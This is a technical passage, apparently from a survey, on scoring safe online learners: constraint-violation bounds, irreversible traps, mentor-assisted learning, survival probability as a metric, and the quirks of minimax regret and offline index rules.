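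Most of this work uses constrained online convex optimization. In each round the learner picks a point from a convex set, such as a combination of power levels, before seeing that round's cost and constraint, both convex functions. Sarkar and Sinha (2025) report in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* that Sinha and Vaze showed in 2024 that a simple algorithm has regret of order √T and violation of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. The algorithm adds each round's constraint to that round's cost, with a weight that rises exponentially with the violation so far, and then takes an ordinary gradient step to reduce the sum.

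This violation bound applies to the positive-part total, whereas the ratio guarantees come with bounds on the signed total. The algorithm is therefore compared with a weaker comparator but must meet a harder safety score.

The 2024 algorithm needs the length of the run in advance, and its violation bound is the same at every point in the run. In a run of a million rounds, it allows a total violation of about 1,000 after 100 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. An operator who might stop early needs a bound that depends on the number of rounds completed. Sarkar and Sinha's version keeps the total violation after t rounds to about √t for every t, which is about 10 after 100 rounds.

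These results assume only that at least one action satisfies every constraint, even with no slack, so they don't need Slater's condition. If ρ is zero, the ratio guarantee falls to zero times the comparator's reward, while the regret guarantee doesn't change.

But there may be no single action that is acceptable in every round, even if each round has one, as Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025) point out in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints*. For example, a heating system might have to stay above one power level in winter and below a lower one in summer. They therefore let the comparator change its action, as long as each action satisfies the constraint in the rounds in which the comparator uses it. Their learner's regret is sublinear if the number of changes is sublinear. They also give bounds that don't require Slater's condition.

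Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, chose a comparator that must satisfy the constraint over every window of K consecutive rounds. The two extremes are K = 1, where it must be within the limit in every round, and K = T, where it is the comparator that no learner can match.

### How low can the violation total go?

*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) shows that, in two dimensions, an algorithm can have regret of order √T and a positive-part violation total of only order T^(1/3). The algorithm takes a gradient step to reduce the cost, then moves to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint seen so far. Researchers had widely believed that, with two or more dimensions, any algorithm with regret of order √T must have violation of at least order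 √T in the worst case.

The set of points that satisfy every constraint so far can only shrink. In one dimension, this set is an interval. Whenever a new constraint puts the learner's point outside the interval, it shortens the interval by at least the distance from that point to the new boundary. These distances can't add up to more than the interval's original length, so total violation stays within a fixed bound however long the run is.

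In two dimensions, a new constraint can put the learner's point a distance p outside the set while removing only a thin sliver. Let w be the width of the old set along the new boundary line. The set then loses at least

$$\text{perimeter: }\sqrt{p^2+\frac{w^2}{4}}-\frac{w}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{area: }\frac{pw}{2}.$$

If w is smaller than p, the perimeter falls by more than p/2. The initial perimeter is bounded, so these rounds add only a constant to the total distance. If w is larger, the product of the losses in area and perimeter is at least p³/4. Both area and perimeter are bounded, so the total distance over T rounds is at most of order T^(1/3).

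The full bound is 4GD·T^(1/3), where D is the diameter of the original set and G is the steepest slope of the constraints. Over a million rounds, that is 400GD. A single breach can be as large as GD, so the bound allows the equivalent of at most 400 worst-case breaches.

The researchers conjectured that in two dimensions the algorithm's violation is in fact constant. Their next paper rules this out for projection-based gradient descent. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, construct a problem in d dimensions on which its violation is at least of order T^((d−1)/(2d)). They also report a 2026 result by Sarkar and Sinha that the same algorithm's violation is at most of order √T in any dimension. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these bounds give:

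| Dimensions | Lower bound on worst-case violation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the two-dimensional construction, the opponent leads the learner along roughly 1,000 nested circles, stopping at about 32 points on each. At every stop, it adds a constraint that cuts off the learner's current point but none of the later ones. The learner breaches a constraint about 32,000 times, each time by about a thousandth of the size of the set, so the violations total about 32. A count of unsafe rounds would be far higher.

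The lower bound covers only this algorithm. The best known lower bound on violation for any learner with √T regret is of order √d, which doesn't grow with the length of the run, so a different algorithm might keep its violation constant.

### Comparing guarantees with different comparators

The first 800 rounds of the Fast and Slow game, 400 hard followed by 400 easy, show how much depends on the comparator. The learner described earlier earns 600. A second, stricter learner plays Fast with probability one half throughout, so its expected excess is never above zero, and it earns 200.

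| Comparator | Its total reward | Regret of the learner that earned 600 | Regret of the stricter learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, within the limit over all 800 rounds | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| Fixed, within the limit over every 600 rounds | 500 | −100 | 300 |
| Within the limit in every round, may change once | 400 | −200 | 200 |
| Fixed, within the limit in every round | 200 | −400 | 0 |

The stricter learner has no regret against the last comparator, although it could have earned 200 more by switching to Fast when the easy rounds began. The other learner has negative regret against three of the comparators, but it played Fast in 300 hard rounds, so its positive-part violation total is 300.

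The comparator determines what kind of guarantee a researcher can prove, though it still doesn't affect the ranking on a single run. Against the first comparator in the table, even the best possible learner has linear regret in the worst case, so a general guarantee has to take another form, such as a ratio. Against the last comparator, an ordinary gradient method has regret of order √T. A learner reported to have √T regret is therefore not necessarily better than one reported to have a ratio of 11.

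If learners may mix strategies and rewards are never negative, √T regret against the every-round comparator implies the ratio guarantee against the whole-run comparator, apart from an error of order √T. This is because the mixture that explained the fraction ρ/(1+ρ) stays within the limit in every round, so the every-round comparator earns at least as much as the mixture. In case A with ρ = 0.5, the every-round comparator plays Risky a third of the time and earns 167. A learner that also earned 167 would have zero regret against that comparator and a ratio of 3 against the whole-run comparator.

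The ratio guarantee doesn't imply low regret. Suppose that conditions don't change over 1,000 rounds, that ρ is 0.1, and that the best permitted strategy earns 700. Both comparators are then the same strategy. Ignoring constants, a regret bound of √T guarantees the learner about 668, while the ratio guarantees at most 64. An algorithm with only the ratio guarantee may still earn close to 700, but its guarantee is lower because it must also hold when conditions change.

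## How should a learner be scored when a mistake cannot be undone?

In the problems described so far, a learner that chose badly in one round could still choose well in the next, but a self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterward. A "trap" is a state that permanently lowers the reward a learner can earn. Most regret bounds assume either that there are no traps or that the learner periodically returns to its starting state.

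### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. A learner has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments that differ only in which action leads to a trap. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them.

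Suppose the good action earns 1 per round for 1,000 rounds and the bad one earns nothing. A third action, waiting, earns 0.5 per round and keeps the other two available. The informed oracle earns 1,000 in total.

| Learner | Regret if Left is good | Regret if Right is good | Worst-case regret | Worst-case chance of Hell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
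| Always waits | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0% |

No learner can have a worst-case regret below 500. A round of waiting earns 0.5 in both worlds, and a round after the choice earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Any learner's expected rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1,000, and so do its expected regrets. Worst-case regret is 500 both for a learner that makes the choice by coin toss and for one that always waits, so it does not distinguish between them.

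The tie depends on how bad Hell is. If the learner lost 9 per round in Hell, the coin toss would have an expected regret of 5,000, while waiting would still have 500. Both regrets would still grow linearly, so growth rates alone would not distinguish them.

The contrast is sharpest when losses are unbounded, as in the model of Liaw and Plaut, where a learner either acts or abstains in each round. They consider situations so varied that their average distance from the learner's experience is infinite. For some reward function, any algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret, while abstaining loses at most 1 per round. Their algorithm acts only when the situation is fairly familiar and the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. Its regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of situations. Regret can therefore penalize recklessness heavily, provided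 the reward function includes the full harm of a catastrophe.

*The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies a bandit with a risk of ruin. No policy can achieve sublinear regret in the usual sense, because every play considerably raises the probability of ruin. The paper therefore aims for Pareto optimality, as in Lattimore's frontier, but over regrets on different problems instead of regrets to different actions. This standard can't distinguish between learners in Heaven or Hell. Every learner's two regrets add up to 1,000 there, so lowering one raises the other and every learner is Pareto-optimal.

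### Why optimality in the limit requires trying everything

A less demanding standard is to ask only that the learner eventually does as well as it can. Let h be everything that has happened up to round t, and let V^π(h) be the learner's expected future reward from then on, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V*(h) is the same quantity for the best policy starting from the same history. A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if

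$$V^*(h)-V^\pi(h)\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. A weaker version requires only that the average gap tends to zero.

Both values are calculated from the learner's own history, so a learner that has fallen into Hell still meets the standard, because even the best policy could do no better from there.

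Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that the standard also drives learners into such states. They assume that the real environment contains no Heaven, meaning that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the learner tries some plan only 20 times, although it keeps getting opportunities to try it again.
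2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the 21st try and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The learner would never make the 21st try in that environment either, because everything it saw would be the same. It would keep missing the maximum reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
4. An asymptotically optimal learner must therefore try every plan infinitely often, as long as opportunities keep arising.

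Some of those plans may be fatal. If a plan destroys the learner with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero. With probability 1, the learner is eventually destroyed or loses all opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe the second outcome as incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many ordinary abilities to become unable to harm itself. The theorem covers any event, so they don't need to define destruction precisely. For the weaker standard, they prove that the event happens or that opportunities for it stop arising regularly.

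A learner that stops exploring for good reasons can fail the standard. In an example from the same paper, one action always earns 0.5, and another earns nothing until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The learner starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the second action will never earn anything, and each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the learner tries it in round 100 and earns nothing, the probability that the action will never earn anything rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the learner stops trying it. If the action starts earning 1 in round 200, the learner never finds out, and its future reward stays below the optimum.

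A reader of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the theorem, asked why the conclusion wasn't simply to use Bayes-optimal learners. Cohen replied that how much such a learner explores depends on its prior, and that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Another reader objected that the theorem requires success even in universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, a possibility people can safely ignore. Cohen answered that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

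As the second reader pointed out, the proof depends on the learner being unable to rule out the trick environment in step 2. A learner that could rule it out would have no reason to make the 21st try. But that would require prior knowledge, which the learner may not use if the evaluator demands optimality in every computable environment.

### Regret measured from the learner's own states

Some versions of regret also leave out the effect of a trap. To show how, Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts. Let s_t be the learner's state in round t and a_t its action. Let s*_t be the state that the comparator would have reached by following its own policy, π*, from the start. In expectation,

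$$R(T)=\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s^*_t,\pi^*(s^*_t))-r(s_t,\pi^*(s_t))\big]}_{\text{state-based regret}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s_t,\pi^*(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{action-based regret}}.$$

State-based regret is the loss from being in worse states than the comparator. Action-based regret is the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the learner actually reached. Suppose one learner goes to Hell in the first round, while another goes to Heaven but makes ten small errors there, each losing that round's reward:

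| Learner | Total reward | State-based regret | Action-based regret | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Hell | 0 | 999 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Goes to Heaven, makes ten errors | 990 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The learner that went to Hell does better on action-based regret alone. This reversal happens because the comparator's reward depends on where each learner ended up, and switching from one fixed comparator to another could never produce it.

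Regret per episode can have the same defect. Kosoy describes a version in which the comparator follows the learner's policy in all earlier episodes and the optimal policy only in the current one. Suppose the 1,000 rounds form ten episodes, and the learner doesn't return to the start between them. Going to Hell in the first round then adds 100 to its regret in the first episode and nothing in the other nine. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to keep this kind of regret low across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

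Action-based regret is still useful for finding where a loss came from. For example, an investigator might want to know whether a pilot handled an emergency well after causing it. But scoring the whole flight requires a comparator that starts from takeoff.

### Scoring the chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score survival directly. Let μ_t be the probability that the learner gets through round t without a catastrophe, given that it got through all the earlier rounds. Its probability of surviving the whole run is the product

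$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t=\mu_1\times\mu_2\times\cdots\times\mu_T.$$

This score separates the two learners that tied on worst-case regret in Heaven or Hell. If going to Hell counts as the catastrophe, the learner that waits survives with probability 1, and the one that tosses a coin survives with probability 0.5.

Multiplying survival probabilities across rounds also reveals small risks that an average would hide. Suppose a learner has a 0.001 chance of catastrophe in every round, while the comparator takes no risk. The learner's average regret, measured in survival probability, is only 0.001 per round, but its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005.

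Here the total risk, the sum of the risks in all the rounds, is 10, so it grows linearly with the number of rounds. Sublinear growth isn't enough either. When the risk in each round is small, the chance of survival is about e raised to minus the total risk:

| Total risk over T rounds | Total, T = 10,000 | Chance of survival | Total, T = 1,000,000 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 | practically zero | 1,000 | practically zero |
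| ln T | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1/T^(1/4) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Regret of order ln T is excellent for a bandit algorithm by the usual standard, but a learner whose total risk grew at that rate would almost certainly not survive. Even a constant total risk of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival. Survival becomes certain in the limit only if total risk tends to zero.

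Within a single run, the total risk never falls, because no round has negative risk. But a longer run can have a smaller total than a shorter one, because the designer can set the learner's caution according to the planned length. In the last row, the average risk per round is 1 in 100,000 for a run of 10,000 rounds and about 1 in 32 million for a run of a million. Plaut and colleagues call this subconstant regret, meaning that the total tends to zero as the planned run gets longer.

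Their comparator is a mentor, a trusted adviser the learner can ask what to do. In the 2024 paper, regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. This difference is uninformative if the mentor is unlikely to survive. Suppose the mentor has a 0.001 chance of catastrophe per round over 10,000 rounds. Its chance of survival is then about 0.00005, so a learner that causes a catastrophe immediately has a regret of only 0.00005.

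The 2025 paper instead subtracts the logarithms of the two chances of survival. A learner with twice the mentor's risk per round has a regret of about 10, even though neither is likely to survive. But the logarithm is undefined if the learner's chance of survival is zero, so this version requires every action to carry some chance of survival.

### Learning from a mentor without entering traps

If a learner were scored only on survival, it could get a perfect score by waiting forever. To earn more reward than it would by waiting, it needs to learn about traps without trying them. Kosoy notes that people often have this knowledge but find it hard to write down, because it is complex and partly intuitive. Kosoy's learner can instead delegate a decision to a mentor and watch what the mentor does.

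The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor's behavior. Under every hypothesis, the mentor must satisfy two conditions. It never takes an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run, and in every state it takes an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. At regular intervals it picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and plans to act optimally under it.
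2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the learner takes it.
3. Otherwise it delegates the decision to the mentor.
4. It updates its beliefs and removes any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

In Heaven or Hell, the mentor goes left under one hypothesis and right under the other. Neither action passes the check, so the learner delegates once, sees which way the mentor goes, and needs no further help.

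Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round, so the effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. The bound on regret against the optimal policy is of order H^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million rounds gives about 32,000 units of regret and 32 delegations. But the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, N, at least as fast as N^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, this factor alone raises the bound to a million, which is the most that any learner could lose.

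### The dispute over the mentor's mistakes

In Kosoy's earlier forum post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the mentor usually takes better actions more often than worse ones, but has some chance of taking any action. Everitt objected that such a mentor would sometimes enter a trap. A learner that delegates to this mentor to avoid traps therefore also has a positive chance p of being trapped, and its regret grows like pT.

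Kosoy agreed that this would follow if p were fixed. But the theorem uses a different policy for each planning horizon, t, and p falls fast enough that p × t grows more slowly than t. The same device makes subconstant regret possible. Everitt's argument applies to a single policy that has to work for runs of any length, whereas each policy in Kosoy's guarantee is designed for a known horizon.

The answer requires a very careful mentor. In Kosoy's example, one action leads to a trap, a second earns nothing, and a third earns 1. The mentor's probability of choosing the trap must fall faster than e^(−t^(2/3)). For a horizon of 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is less than 1 in 10⁴³, although a probability well below 1 in 1,000 per round would already make survival likely. The mentor may choose the second action almost half the time. The learner can do much better than the mentor by observing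 which action the mentor chooses most often and then repeating it.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) replaced this requirement with the two conditions of the later paper. The mentor no longer has to favor the optimal action, but it must never enter a trap. Kosoy called even this condition unrealistic for humans. It also makes the model unsuitable for studying how AI might prevent catastrophes, since it assumes the mentor can already avoid all of them.

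In a comment on that post, Cohen suspected that the result was restricted to environments without traps, because a step in the proof assumes the learner can reach every state from the starting state. The objection seems mistaken, because being able to reach a state doesn't mean being able to leave it. The learner can reach both Heaven and Hell from the start, but it can't return from either. Removing states that the learner could never reach doesn't change the problem.

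### When similar situations call for similar actions

Kosoy's method needs a finite set of states. Plaut and colleagues wanted to cover a learner that never meets the same situation twice, but asking a mentor isn't enough to make every such problem learnable. Suppose, for example, that each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. Knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about any other.

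If the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections. About half its guesses are wrong, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to about 900,000 × 0.5/40,000 = 11.25, which leaves a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival. The mentor always survives. The 2024 paper uses a construction like this to prove that any algorithm's worst-case regret tends to 1, the highest possible value, if the number of questions is sublinear in the number of rounds.

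To get a positive result, the learner must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn by ordinary prediction when mistakes aren't catastrophic. The example fails this condition because the mentor could follow any of 2^10,000 different patterns. A further assumption, local generalization, limits the damage from applying the mentor's advice in a similar situation. If μ(s, a) is the chance of surviving action a in situation s, and π^m is the mentor's policy, then

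$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\ \le\ L\,\|s-s'\|$$

for any two situations s and s′. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one should be nearly as good for the other. Without some such assumption, every departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal.

The 2025 paper extends the method from survival to reward in environments with traps. It builds the guarantee in three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions because each one turns a harder problem into an easier one. Suppose one number describes each situation, the run lasts a million rounds, and constants and logarithms are ignored:

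1. **Predicting the mentor.** The learner asks for the mentor's choice in about 32,000 randomly chosen rounds and uses the answers to train an ordinary prediction algorithm. The algorithm's prediction is wrong in about 32 of the million rounds.
2. **Avoiding catastrophe.** The learner also asks whenever the situation is more than 0.001 away from all the relevant situations it has asked about before. This adds about 1,000 questions and limits the extra risk from each wrong prediction to about 0.001. The total extra risk is therefore about 32 × 0.001 = 0.032.
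3. **Earning reward.** A wrong action may lead to a worse state for the rest of the run, so each unit of extra risk can lose up to a million units of reward. The regret is at most about 0.032 × 1,000,000 = 32,000.

The third step is another reason the total risk has to tend to zero. If the risk stayed at 0.1 however long the run was, the bound on lost reward would be a tenth of the run's length, so it would grow linearly.

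With n numbers describing each situation, both the regret and the number of questions in the 2025 paper are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The 2024 algorithm has a lower bound on risk but may need more questions. For a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Dimensions n | Extra risk (2024) | Questions (2024) | Extra risk (2025) | Questions (2025) | Reward regret (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
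| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 | 0.10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 530,000 | 530,000 |

With ten dimensions, the newer bound allows a learner to ask in more than half the rounds and still lose more than half the reward. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because it has to measure the distance between situations perfectly and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is an unsolved problem. They suggest starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

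### Is the mentor a fair comparator?

The informed oracle in Heaven or Hell knows something the learner cannot safely discover, so linear regret is unavoidable. A learner can get a mentor's knowledge by asking. Kosoy argues in the original post of the 2017 forum discussion that prior knowledge limits what any learner can guarantee, and proves that if the mentor has only beliefs about the environment, the learner can still approach the best result those beliefs allow. If the mentor doesn't know which way Heaven is and therefore waits, a learner that also waits has no regret, which is reasonable because asking would not have helped it.

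But needless caution may also make the mentor wait. Suppose a safe ten-round test would show which action is good, but the mentor never runs it. A learner that copies the mentor has zero regret against it but earns only 500, when it could have earned about 990. Regret against the mentor leaves out this loss, just as regret against the default action does.

Kosoy compares the learner with the optimal policy, so the mentor's timidity doesn't lower the standard. The bounds require the mentor to take an optimal action with at least some minimum probability ε > 0, and they get worse as ε shrinks. With two actions, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the regret bound by about 3 and the bound on delegations by about 28.

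Cohen and colleagues take another approach with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to the mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to defer. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. It can also do better because it uses what it has learned to choose its own actions, and it outperformed a weak mentor in a simple simulated environment. Cohen and colleagues also point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar, even if the mentor couldn't recognize the danger. Watching what the mentor does can therefore protect a learner better than asking the mentor to approve its plans.

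However good the mentor is, regret against it should be reported with the number of questions asked, because a learner that asks in every round has no regret but never becomes independent. Plaut and colleagues report the two separately because they see no clear way to weigh one against the other. An operator who knows how much reward to deduct for each question can combine them. In Heaven or Hell, a single question to a mentor who knows the answer raises expected reward from 500 to 1,000, so it is worth asking if the deduction is less than 500.

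However, the number of questions is a poor measure of caution. In the one-dimensional example, about 32,000 of the 33,000 questions are random checks that train the prediction algorithm, which the learner asks whether or not the situation is familiar. It asks only about 1,000 because a situation is unfamiliar. Reporting the two kinds separately would show how much of the mentor's time went to training and how much to avoiding danger.

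## Can worst-case regret tell a cautious learner from a reckless one?

In Heaven or Hell, the learner that always waits and the learner that tosses a coin have the same worst-case regret. Such ties also occur when no mistake is fatal, and a single choice is enough to show why.

Suppose a hospital must stock one of two drugs before it knows which of two strains of a disease will arrive. Drug X would cure 8 patients if strain 1 arrives and 2 if strain 2 arrives. Drug Y would cure 4 if strain 1 arrives and 5 if strain 2 arrives. Nobody knows how likely each strain is.

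The maximin rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the option with the highest guaranteed payoff. Here that is Y, which cures at least 4 patients. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best one in each state and picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. X falls short by at most 3 (if strain 2 arrives) and Y by at most 4 (if strain 1 arrives), so minimax regret picks X.

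Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer Savage's rule, minimax regret. If every option does badly in one disaster scenario, a rule like maximin chooses based on that scenario alone, even if the choice makes almost no difference there. Regret leaves out losses that all the options share. In random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, minimax regret led to costs about 4% lower on average.

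### How an option nobody takes can change the choice

Now add drug Z, which would cure nobody if strain 1 arrives and 9 patients if strain 2 does.

| Drug | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Lowest payoff | Worst regret, X and Y only | Worst regret with Z added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 9 | 0 | – | 8 |

Minimax regret now picks Y instead of X, although Z has the highest worst-case regret of the three. This is an example of the reversal mentioned earlier. Adding Z raises the standard for strain 2 from 5 to 9 but leaves the standard for strain 1 unchanged, so X's worst-case regret rises by 4 and Y's stays the same.

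Maximin does not have this problem. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes, for a general version of the rule, that adding or removing options does not change how the others are ranked.

This matters for safe learning because some comparators are allowed to use forbidden actions. Suppose Z is too toxic to prescribe. X has the lower worst-case regret when measured against the best permitted drug, but Y does when the comparison includes forbidden drugs. Letting the comparator use a second forbidden drug can reverse the ranking again. If that drug would cure 14 patients with strain 1 and none with strain 2, the worst-case regrets become 7 for X and 10 for Y. The ranking of two permitted drugs therefore depends on how well the forbidden ones would have worked.

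Only some forbidden actions have this effect. Under one of the axioms that Anderson and Zachary list for minimax regret, if an existing option is at least as good as a new one in every state, adding the new one can't change the choice unless the rule picks it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar axiom for decisions that also depend on data. A forbidden action can therefore matter only if it would beat every permitted action in at least one state. Unfortunately, most actions worth forbidding meet this condition, because a rule is needed only when an action is sometimes tempting.

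Because the minimax-regret choice depends on the menu, it can also be manipulated. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the cheapest in even one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable alternative. In one of their examples, a planner who can choose among three projects builds only the second. If the third is unavailable, the planner builds the first and second, even though the third wasn't chosen when it was available. Anderson and Zachary also show that any rule based on a continuous function of regrets that avoids this problem amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. An evaluator who wants to use regret without depending on the menu therefore has to assign a probability to each scenario.

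One good argument supports keeping unavailable options in the comparison. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) considers options that a person has lost through earlier choices. If these are dropped from the comparison, a person who minimizes regret may abandon a plan halfway through without having learned anything new. Keeping them in prevents such reversals. This supports counting options that a learner lost through its own choices, but not actions that were forbidden from the start, because the learner never had those available.

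### Choosing from a fixed dataset

The difference between caution and recklessness should be clearest in offline learning, where the learner can't explore and must choose an action based on a fixed set of past results. Optimism helps an ordinary bandit algorithm because even a disappointing trial provides information for later rounds, but an offline learner has no later rounds in which to use it.

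Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare rules that give each action an index and pick the highest:

$$\text{index}_i=\hat\mu_i+\frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward observed for action i, $n_i$ is the number of times that action was tried, and c represents the designer's attitude to uncertainty. Let $\beta=\sqrt{2\ln(K/\delta)}$, where K is the number of actions and δ is a small error probability. Setting c = −β gives the pessimistic rule, which uses the lower end of each confidence interval; c = β gives the optimistic rule, which uses the upper end; and c = 0 gives the greedy rule, which ignores uncertainty.

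Suppose a clinic has records of 400 patients on a treatment called Old, with an average result of 0.6, and four on a treatment called New, with an average of 0.7. Individual results have a standard deviation of 1. Assume Old's true mean is 0.6 and New's is either 0.3 or 0.9. With δ = 0.05, β is about 2.72.

| Rule | Old's index | New's index | Choice | Regret if New's mean is 0.3 | Regret if New's mean is 0.9 |
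|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.46 | −0.66 | Old | 0 | 0.3 |
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.70 | New | 0.3 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 0.74 | 2.06 | New | 0.3 | 0 |

Very little pessimism is enough to prefer Old, since any c below about −0.22 will do. Yet all three rules have a worst-case regret of 0.3. Tossing a coin between the treatments would have an expected regret of 0.15 in either case, which is a better score than any of the three. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a similar example, in which randomizing between two actions halves the regret.

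Maximin does distinguish them. Old guarantees an average of 0.6 and New only 0.3, so it picks Old.

### Why all the rules tie

The tie isn't specific to these numbers. Xiao and colleagues define regret as an average over all the datasets that a problem could have produced, and they prove that every index rule with c between −β and β is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. For any such rule, the worst-case regret is of order

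$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\min}}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of trials of the least-tried action. No rule of any kind can improve on this order.

The upper bound comes from adding four errors. When the confidence intervals hold, the learner underestimates the best action by at most $\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ and overestimates the action it picks by at most the same amount. The adjustment c can add up to $\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ to each of these errors. The regret is therefore at most $4\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, whether the adjustment is upward or downward.

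The least-tried action determines the bound because it can be much better than it looks, in which case a pessimist does badly, or much worse, in which case an optimist does. A million more patients on Old would leave the bound unchanged. The bound is also loose. The most anyone can lose is 1, but with two actions the bound falls below 1 only when each action has more than about 200 trials.

The theorem assumes that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that extreme results are no more common than under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Rare disasters violate these assumptions and break the tie. Suppose New usually gives 0.7, but each use has a 1% chance of a loss of 300, so its true mean is about −2.3. Four trials miss the danger 96% of the time, and the greedy and optimistic rules then choose New, which gives them an expected regret of about 2.8. The pessimistic rule still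 picks Old, and loses only 0.3 if New has a mean of 0.9. Worst-case regret therefore penalizes recklessness in this case, as it does with the unbounded losses described earlier.

### Why no rule is best on every problem

Since worst-case regret doesn't separate the rules, one could compare them problem by problem. For ordinary bandits, researchers call an algorithm instance-optimal if it does about as well on each problem as any reasonable algorithm could. Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule is instance-optimal in this sense, even with two actions.

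For example, suppose a learner has 100 trials of each of two actions, whose true means differ by 0.3. The greedy rule picks the worse one about 1.7% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.005. Another rule leans toward the first action, picking it unless the second looks better by more than 0.2. The outcome depends on which action is better:

| Rule | Regret if the first action is better | Regret if the second is better |
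|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Leans toward the first action | 0.00006 | 0.072 |

A mirror-image rule would do equally well when the second action is better. To be instance-optimal, a single rule would need regret close to 0.00006 in both cases. But the lowest possible worst-case regret over the pair, which the greedy rule achieves, is more than 80 times as high. With 400 trials of each action and a lean of 0.1, the factor is about 1,400.

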